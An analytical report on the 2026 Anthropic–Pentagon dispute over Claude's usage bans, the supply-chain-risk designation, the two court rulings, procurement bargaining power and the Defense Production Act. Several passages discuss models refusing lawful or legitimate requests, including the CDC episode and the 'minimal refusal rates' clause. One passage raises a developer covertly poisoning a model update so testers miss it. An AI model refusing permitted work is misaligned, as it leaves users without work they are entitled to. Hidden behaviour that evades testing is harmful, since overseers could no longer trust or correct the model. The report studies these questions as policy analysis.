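The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Emil Michael for the Pentagon exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. In these emails, Amodei gave a practical reason for the surveillance ban alongside the legal one he later made public. He wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

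Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general rule by giving officials 180 days to put the any-lawful-use term into AI contracts. The argument also became public that month. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

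Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest the model was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would formally designate it a supply chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans.

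Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to make the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

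Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining the risk afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

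### How a supplier shapes use without an off switch

In the memorandum, Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation because it thought someone had crossed a red line. The government later backed away from this. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has handed the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. Michael still warned of a shut-off in a declaration of 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that live access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

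This holds for Claude Gov but would not hold for every way of buying a model. Anthropic's ordinary commercial service has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything or report to Anthropic. The difference affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version it was using refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A military that moves onto ordinary commercial services, as Google's Joshua Marcuse recommends for cloud computing, should probably check which safeguards come with them.

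Even without live access, a developer has some influence over what a military does with its model, most visibly through the contract. Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly whether the Pentagon was complying. It would have had to learn of a breach some other way and then go to court or stop supplying new models. Such a ban is therefore weak during an operation, though an agency that respects its contracts will still follow it when planning.

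Through training, a developer influences which requests a model will refuse and which tasks it does well, and those tendencies remain when the model is copied to a classified network. A contract that lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose does not ensure that the model will carry out every lawful request or do so well. A supplier could sign such a contract in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful orders, because training is imprecise and can produce behavior the developer did not intend.

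The government eventually stressed updates as a way Anthropic might tamper with Claude. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one, since it cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might still "poison" a future version in a way that testers would miss.

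Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to make hidden changes to Claude or that existing tests would miss them. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That helped Anthropic in court, but it also means that any danger from hidden changes applies equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so excluding one supplier would not remove it. Testers can only learn how a model responds to the prompts they try, and Hegseth wants new models available to users within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to try many.

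### The California ruling under the 2010 law

The law at issue in California, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system to spy on or degrade it. A defence secretary who finds such a risk may exclude the source from those systems. Before doing so, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

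On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. She read the definition as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and found that openly insisting on a contract term was unrelated to them. She did not think that being stubborn or asking awkward questions made a supplier a potential adversary.

She also found that officials had skipped the safeguards. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, and the under secretary for intelligence had not written one. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six letters to congressional committees discussed any. One obvious alternative was to accept Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

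The free-speech part of the ruling depended on the government's motive. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Judge Lin found for Anthropic at every step. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

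Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. Judge Lin did not accept this, because the same bans had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She also pointed out that if Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, as the government's lawyers argued, signing the contract would not have removed the danger.

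Judge Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court had required notice unless officials could show a particular need for urgency. Judge Lin thought an exchange of letters could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off.

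Judge Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling under the 2018 law

Hegseth's other legal basis was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713. A company must bring any challenge to an exclusion under this law directly to the D.C. Circuit. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed after the oral argument in May that the act had seen little use before.

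On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk) against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and sided with the government.

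The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas traced the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions.

Most of the disagreement was about the verb "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar bad actors in mind, so the law required a supplier to intend harm. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority relied on ordinary definitions instead. To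 manipulate something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a bad motive, so the court considered Anthropic's actions without regard to its reasons. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but it quotes the opinion directly on these points.

Under that reading, the government did not have to show that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology and concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority",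 as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk for refusing contract terms, not for anything it said (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The court also rejected the claim that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first. That result is a little hard to reconcile with the previous month's Hesai decision, although the two cases arose under different laws.

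Judge Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation, also considered the law's legislative history, and came to the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable would present a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk.

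The text partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest bad intent, and judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the words before it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and "extract data" does not obviously require malice. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, written for Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

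Judge Henderson's warning seems the more serious difficulty. Software licences commonly restrict what a customer may do, so on the majority's reading many suppliers could qualify as risks, and their main protection would be the secretary's good judgement. The majority's approach does fit a commander's needs better, because a model that refuses a lawful order at a critical moment causes the same trouble whether its developer was malicious or cautious.

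### Whether the rulings conflict

The rulings can both be right about what the statutes mean, because the courts interpreted different laws. Judge Lin interpreted one about what an "adversary" might do to "subvert" a system, and the D.C. Circuit interpreted one that uses the broader word "manipulate". The courts also emphasized different facts. Judge Lin focused on Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models, while the D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to restrictions already built into the model, which work without such access.

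The free-speech holdings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same people and the same week. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government, so it is hard to tell which Hegseth was reacting to. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he tied the designation to the contract and apparently would have dropped the threat if Anthropic had signed. Michael's memorandum supports Judge Lin's view, because it lists the company's public conduct as part of the risk. The posts by the president and Hegseth on 27 February contain ample evidence for both views. Judge Lin's account better explains the tone and breadth of those posts, but the contract dispute alone might well have led to a narrower exclusion.

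Both rulings remained in force after 25 September. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but the California ruling against the wider bans and the designation under the older law still stands. The government had appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary order, but both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either through the same three judges or through the full court. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.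 Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how the full court would rule on the word "manipulate".

### Democratic command and the private veto

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. Hegseth put it more strongly, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

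"Veto" poorly describes most of what Anthropic asked for, because the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop it. Michael's memorandum described a further demand, for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but Judge Lin found no evidence of one apart from the usage limits themselves. In a later declaration, Michael explained the phrase by pointing to a 4 December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

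If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was offering some flexibility, and the offer made its position worse. A fixed ban keeps company executives out of decisions during an operation, but it allows no exceptions in an emergency. If the company can grant exceptions by telephone, a military decision may depend on a private executive during the emergency. Amodei's public position is that the contract should name the excluded uses in advance, which avoids the telephone call but accepts the rigidity. Someone who finds both options unacceptable has a good reason to want a supplier that sets no limits of its own.

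The government's other example of interference is weaker. An unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael took it as questioning whether the use was proper. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or about Claude's abilities. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

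Thayer's point about uncertainty is stronger when a restriction is vaguely worded. A commander might reasonably wonder whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers a defensive battery that fires by itself at incoming aircraft, or how much analysis of Americans' data counts as mass surveillance. More precise drafting could resolve some of these cases but probably not all, and the Pentagon would not want to discover the unresolved ones during a war.

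One difficulty with the any-lawful-use term is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. The department's own lawyers will usually decide first, often on classified questions that no court will see for years, if ever. The term gives effect to a democratic decision where Congress has passed a clear rule, but it leaves the choice to the executive where Congress has not considered what AI makes possible, as Amodei argues about surveillance. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, so the government still has the better claim to decide. But that claim is weaker than the phrase "democratic command" suggests, and it depends on Congress and the courts checking how officials use their discretion.

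### The right to refuse and punishment for refusing

Even if the government completely won the argument over command, that would show only that the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The government's measures went well beyond refusing those terms, and their legal standing differs.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Anthropic, as a seller to the Pentagon | Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do this |
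| Exclusion under the 2010 law | Suppliers to national security systems | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| President's order to stop using Anthropic's products | All federal agencies | Judge Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic | Every firm that does business with the military | The government concedes that no statute authorised it |

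The best argument for a formal exclusion is that the Pentagon could have cancelled its own contract with Anthropic and still found Claude inside other companies' products, since the model reached classified networks through Palantir. Government lawyers made this argument in California. Judge Lin answered that Michael had not given this reason at the time, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with unwanted subcontractors. Her answer matters for whether the designation was lawful, but a department that depends on integrators still needs some way to control what they build into their products.

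It is harder to explain why officials needed to call the company a security threat. Hegseth's alternative plan, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, makes little sense if he believed the company might sabotage the model. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the determination. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to press reports the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Perhaps officials trusted Anthropic to help find software flaws but not in combat, though the government gave Judge Lin no evidence for that explanation.

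The measures had effects outside the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. It estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed to the company's strong growth in the spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures by then.

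CCIA fears that technology firms will now be more wary of defence work. It and three other trade associations told the courts that their members could face similar treatment without any finding or process. The largest suppliers have shown little sign of wariness so far. Eight companies agreed in May, two months after the designation, to put their technology on classified networks. But a company that already intended to accept the Pentagon's terms had little to fear from the designation, and the eight companies' decisions do not show how many smaller firms chose not to bid or how many employees kept an objection to themselves.

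### What OpenAI and Google accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to staff that The Information later published. His verdict warrants some caution because he was writing about a direct competitor on the day it replaced his company.

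OpenAI's safety layer is presumably software around the model that screens requests or answers. If so, it can block a request, whereas Anthropic wrote a ban into its contract and had no technical way to enforce it on Claude Gov. The layer's value depends on who controls its settings and whether the Pentagon can have them changed. Such a layer is also in tension with an any-lawful-use term. If it stops lawful military requests, it looks much like the built-in restrictions that counted against Claude at the D.C. Circuit. If it stops only unlawful ones, OpenAI has agreed to little more than the law already requires, though a technical check on illegal use could still be worth having.

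Google's position is not well documented, but it can be inferred. Google put Gemini on GenAI.mil within months of the Pentagon telling Anthropic that joining the portal meant giving up every usage restriction, so it presumably accepted that condition or something close to it. OpenAI and xAI joined after the 180-day period in Hegseth's January directive had ended, so their contracts should also contain the any-lawful-use term.

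Employees of OpenAI and Google who disagreed with the government's treatment of Anthropic filed a brief supporting the company at the D.C. Circuit, in a personal capacity. Staff protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but this time both companies kept supplying the Pentagon.

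## How much bargaining power a military has over firms with mostly civilian customers

OpenAI and Google kept supplying the Pentagon in 2026, while Anthropic lost its position as a supplier because it would not drop two limits on Claude. The contract money is very unlikely to have decided either outcome, since a Pentagon contract is a small part of any large AI developer's business. A customer that small can usually get a good price but has trouble getting the product redesigned for its needs. When the US government has obtained more, it has mostly relied on rivalry between developers or on powers that other customers lack.

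### Why commercial AI is cheap for a military

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop but comparatively little to supply to one more customer. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, and it would have spent almost all of that without the Pentagon as a customer. Every request still uses chips and electricity, and a classified network also needs secure hosting and staff with security clearances.

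Civilian sales can lower the price a military pays for AI. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training, and serving the military costs it another $60 million. With the military as its only customer, it would have to charge $10.06 billion a year to break even. If businesses and consumers already cover the $10 billion, the developer gains from any military contract worth more than $60 million a year. Competition from rivals in the same position would push the price down towards that figure. The military might then pay $100 million a year for a model that would have cost it $10 billion a year to develop alone.

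The same figures explain why the military has little influence over the product. A developer that loses the $100 million contract also saves the $60 million it spent on serving it, so it is only $40 million a year worse off. It would not spend $200 million a year on military features to keep the contract. A shipyard that sells only to the navy will redesign a submarine on request, because it has no other use for its docks and workers. The navy has this power because it is a monopsony, or sole buyer, and a military loses most of that power when it is one customer among millions.

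A small customer can still get good terms if several sellers offer similar products. The Pentagon can ask every developer for a concession that costs little money, such as an any-lawful-use term, and drop any that refuses. It did roughly this in 2026. It would find it much harder to make the whole industry build something that civilian customers do not want.

### How small the Pentagon's business is

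In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced four awards worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million combined (CDAO, 2025). For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to figures Fortune published in October. The awards' combined ceiling is about 0.1% of those companies' planned spending for the year, which totals up to about $740 billion.

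The comparison is rough. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and actual payments could be far lower. Also, only Google belongs to both groups of companies, and its award is about 0.1% of Alphabet's planned spending. OpenAI's contract is better compared with its research spending. The two-year contract could bring in about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the company's 2025 research and development spending.

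The Pentagon also buys much more AI and computing than these four awards cover. Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a post on a personal blog, collects some of the larger figures:

- Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System began at $480 million and has grown to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.
- Palantir's agreement with the US Army, signed in July 2025, is worth up to $10 billion and replaced 75 separate software contracts.
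- The four cloud companies in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability received over $3.9 billion in orders within three years.
- The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, against an AI budget of $1.8 billion the year before.

The last increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the later figure includes autonomous systems, which may include a lot of drones and other hardware. Even with those systems counted, $13.4 billion is less than 2% of the four companies' planned investment.

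The Pentagon has much more bargaining power over small suppliers. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, found that more than 300 contractors held smaller Pentagon AI contracts, most of them worth six or seven figures. A start-up that gets most of its income from one such contract is in much the same position as the shipyard.

In principle, the Pentagon could become a far bigger customer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the coming year. If officials moved 5% of that to AI, they would have over $50 billion to spend, about four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and developers would find them hard to ignore. But the same budget must also cover salaries, maintenance, ships and munitions, and Congress decides how to divide it.

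Congress is also often late to pass the military's budget. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 on stopgap funding, which the Senate Appropriations Committee describes as a first. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November 2026 because the current one runs out on 11 December. By default, stopgaps hold most spending at existing levels and leave out new programmes, so the White House had to ask for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes. A developer deciding whether to build something for the military has to allow for the chance that the money will arrive late or not at all, a risk that ordinary business customers seldom present.

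### Whose revenue comes from government

Companies with publicly traded shares have to report where their revenue comes from, and the weapons makers' figures look nothing like the estimates for AI developers. Dubach gives these shares:

| Company | Share of revenue | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% | Government contracts |
| Palantir | 53.7% in 2025 | Government customers of all kinds |
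| Boeing | 35.8% in 2024 | Defence business |
| OpenAI | About 5% | Government work, unsourced estimate |
| Anthropic | About 2% | Government work, unsourced estimate |

The two estimates at the bottom are weak evidence. Dubach puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, and 5% of that would be about $650 million. The Pentagon award could have supplied only about $100 million a year, so the 5% estimate looks high unless OpenAI had a lot of other government business. A public filing would help, but OpenAI's share-sale prospectus was still confidential in July, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). PitchBook also warned that comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic set net revenue against gross, so the two companies' percentages may not be comparable.

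The awards themselves are a safer basis for an estimate. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on either company over two years, it would have supplied less than 1% of that company's revenue.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a different kind of supplier because it started as a rocket launch company with important government customers. *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus had to disclose how much of its revenue comes from the US government. The Pentagon could in theory use launch contracts to put pressure on xAI, but SpaceX could also put pressure on the Pentagon, since the military needs its rockets.

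Dubach expects the government share of AI developers' revenue to rise towards Palantir's, but is more confident about the direction than the timing. Dubach argues that developers losing billions of dollars a year will value government contracts because the contracts last for years and the customer does not leave when a rival releases a better model. Palantir's history only partly supports this prediction, because its government share fell from 58.2% in 2021 to 53.7% in 2025 as its commercial business grew. A developer whose civilian sales are growing quickly can take on a lot of military work without coming to depend on it. If civilian growth stalled while the losses continued, the Pentagon's bargaining position could improve quickly.

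### Hold-up on both sides

AI developers are less vulnerable than shipyards to hold-up, in which one side exploits investments that the other cannot use elsewhere. A developer's largest investment is its base model, which it can sell to other customers if the Pentagon decides not to buy. The Pentagon therefore does not have to fund the research in advance to persuade developers to do it, as it often does with weapons.

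Some of a developer's spending is tied to the military, though. Anthropic went through long vetting for its clearance and built Claude Gov, and a developer may also need separate staff and offices for classified work. Once it has paid for these, the government can ask for new terms, knowing that the developer would lose the investment by leaving. Anthropic's experience partly fits this, because the Pentagon demanded an end to usage limits that it had previously accepted. The Pentagon would presumably answer that it was free to ask for different terms in a new, wider agreement. In either case, Anthropic could afford to refuse because it could still sell most of what it had built.

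The military loses bargaining power after it signs a contract, because it connects its data to the supplier's system, trains its staff and reorganises its work, and none of that investment moves easily to a rival. The supplier can then ask for more money or set conditions at renewal. The growth in the Maven contract's price is not enough on its own to establish whether Palantir did this, because a system with more users also costs more to run.

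A buyer can best protect itself before it commits, while several companies still want the contract. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) examines. The guidance aims to secure the rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. Such rights reduce the danger of hold-up for a system the military already has. But in AI the next model may matter more, and these rights do not oblige a developer to sell it to the military at a reasonable price.

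### What the Pentagon obtained in its contracts

The records that The Intercept won in its lawsuit run to more than 400 pages. They cover the four awards of July 2025 and some later amendments, and they describe much more than a purchase of software. According to Biddle, all four companies agreed to provide their best language models and to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to:

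- brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop;
- forecast the risks of coming models, so that the military avoids "strategic surprise";
- comment on the department's own strategy for adopting AI;
- send engineers and policy experts to simulated exercises.

Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

In return, the companies could receive test data for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and information about the department's plans. This is valuable to a developer that wants more military business. A customer that brings in less than 1% of a supplier's revenue could not normally expect so much access to the supplier's thinking, and the Pentagon seems to have gained it partly by offering this information.

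Pentagon officials who rely on a seller to explain what its product can do, and what risks it poses, are badly placed to bargain with that seller. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers had a conflict of interest when they reported their own products' risks, and that their forecasts tended to stress dangers that suited them. The Brennan Center, the legal policy institute that published Toh and Ayoub's report, likewise warns that industry leaders are helping to shape policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. The Pentagon probably should still ask developers about their next models, since they know more about them than anyone else, but it needs other advice as well.

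The later amendments went further, but the government blacked out much of the text. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government withheld in full the amendment's section called "System Oversight". The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified networks, so the public cannot yet compare their terms.

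The most disputed document is an updated version of OpenAI's contract. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon used it to seek a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would turn down military requests as rarely as possible. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also denies that the final contract contains the clause.

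Several facts cast doubt on that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of that version. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation some hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The evidence is not conclusive, since agencies sometimes release the wrong papers, and the dispute will probably last until someone publishes the signed contract.

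If OpenAI accepted the clause, the Pentagon obtained a change to the model's own behaviour, which suggests more bargaining power than its share of the market would predict. If OpenAI rejected the clause, it refused a Pentagon demand in private and kept its contract, only weeks before Anthropic refused a different demand in public and lost its place. The Pentagon could also have made the request for reasons unrelated to surveillance, because commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate work on weapons or disease and a military user would want fewer such refusals.

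OpenAI also won a concession from the Pentagon. Its February agreement, which its chief executive Sam Altman called "definitely rushed", came on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Three days later OpenAI announced additional language, under which the department understands the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. That is close to the surveillance Amodei had objected to. The limit covers only deliberate monitoring, and outsiders cannot see how anyone enforces it. Still, the Pentagon had just lost its main classified model and needed a replacement, which put OpenAI in a good position to ask for terms.

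### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to get what the Pentagon had not got by bargaining. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a president can no longer use the act to seize a company's property.

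The Defense Production Act has three remaining titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII includes a power to gather information, which the Biden administration used to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the act. The legal position depends on what the government demands of a model developer, and there are three main possibilities.

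The mildest is a priority order for a service the company already sells. The government can attach a priority rating and a delivery date to a contract (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A developer without enough computing power for all its customers would then have to serve the Pentagon first. Officials use this power regularly, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. A priority order would not have settled the argument with Anthropic, which was about conditions of use, not waiting times.

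The government might instead demand the same model without the supplier's contractual limits. It could argue that the product is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The act's very broad wording also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that a version of Claude without limits is a product it does not sell to anyone. The regulations also let a company reject a priority order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the act slightly favours the government, but neither side is certain to win. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so there are few precedents.

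The most drastic demand would be for a model retrained to remove its built-in refusals, which looks much more like a new product. The act does not clearly say that a president can make a company supply something it does not ordinarily make, and courts have recently been sceptical when agencies claim large powers under vague laws. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. A developer might argue that its training choices are expression, so forced retraining would violate its right to free speech, a question courts have not settled.

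The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI relied on an older and vaguer law. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel firms, so the government would start from a stronger position under that act.

A model with "minimal refusal rates" would probably need some retraining. On Rozenshtein's analysis, the Pentagon's legal power is therefore weakest over the change it asked OpenAI to make, and it is likely to need a developer's consent.

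Before using Title I, the president must also find, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would be awkward to call one company's model scarce and essential while telling reporters that several others can replace it.

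Even a government that won in court might not get what it wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, imagines a conflict in which officials gradually take control of Anthropic. They first obtain an existing model, which falls behind the competition within a few months, and then force the company to retrain a newer one. The work takes twice as long as usual, because employees become slower and more cautious, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors and customers begin to worry about political interference. In the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

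The mechanism is plausible, because much of a laboratory's skill lies with researchers who can easily find other jobs. The full collapse is more doubtful. Anthropic's business grew strongly in the spring of 2026 despite its open conflict with the government, although Judge Lin had suspended the measures against it by then and nobody had forced it to build anything. The argument also applies better to a long relationship than to an emergency, because a government that needed one existing model for a few months might not care what happened to the company's research.

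A threat can be useful even if its legal basis is uncertain. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene quickly. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who writes that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage" without anyone invoking it. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead. A smaller company with less money for lawyers might have given in.

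Most of the act's powers may soon expire. They were due to end on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets out the language of the extension, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the law in early September. The powers previously lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

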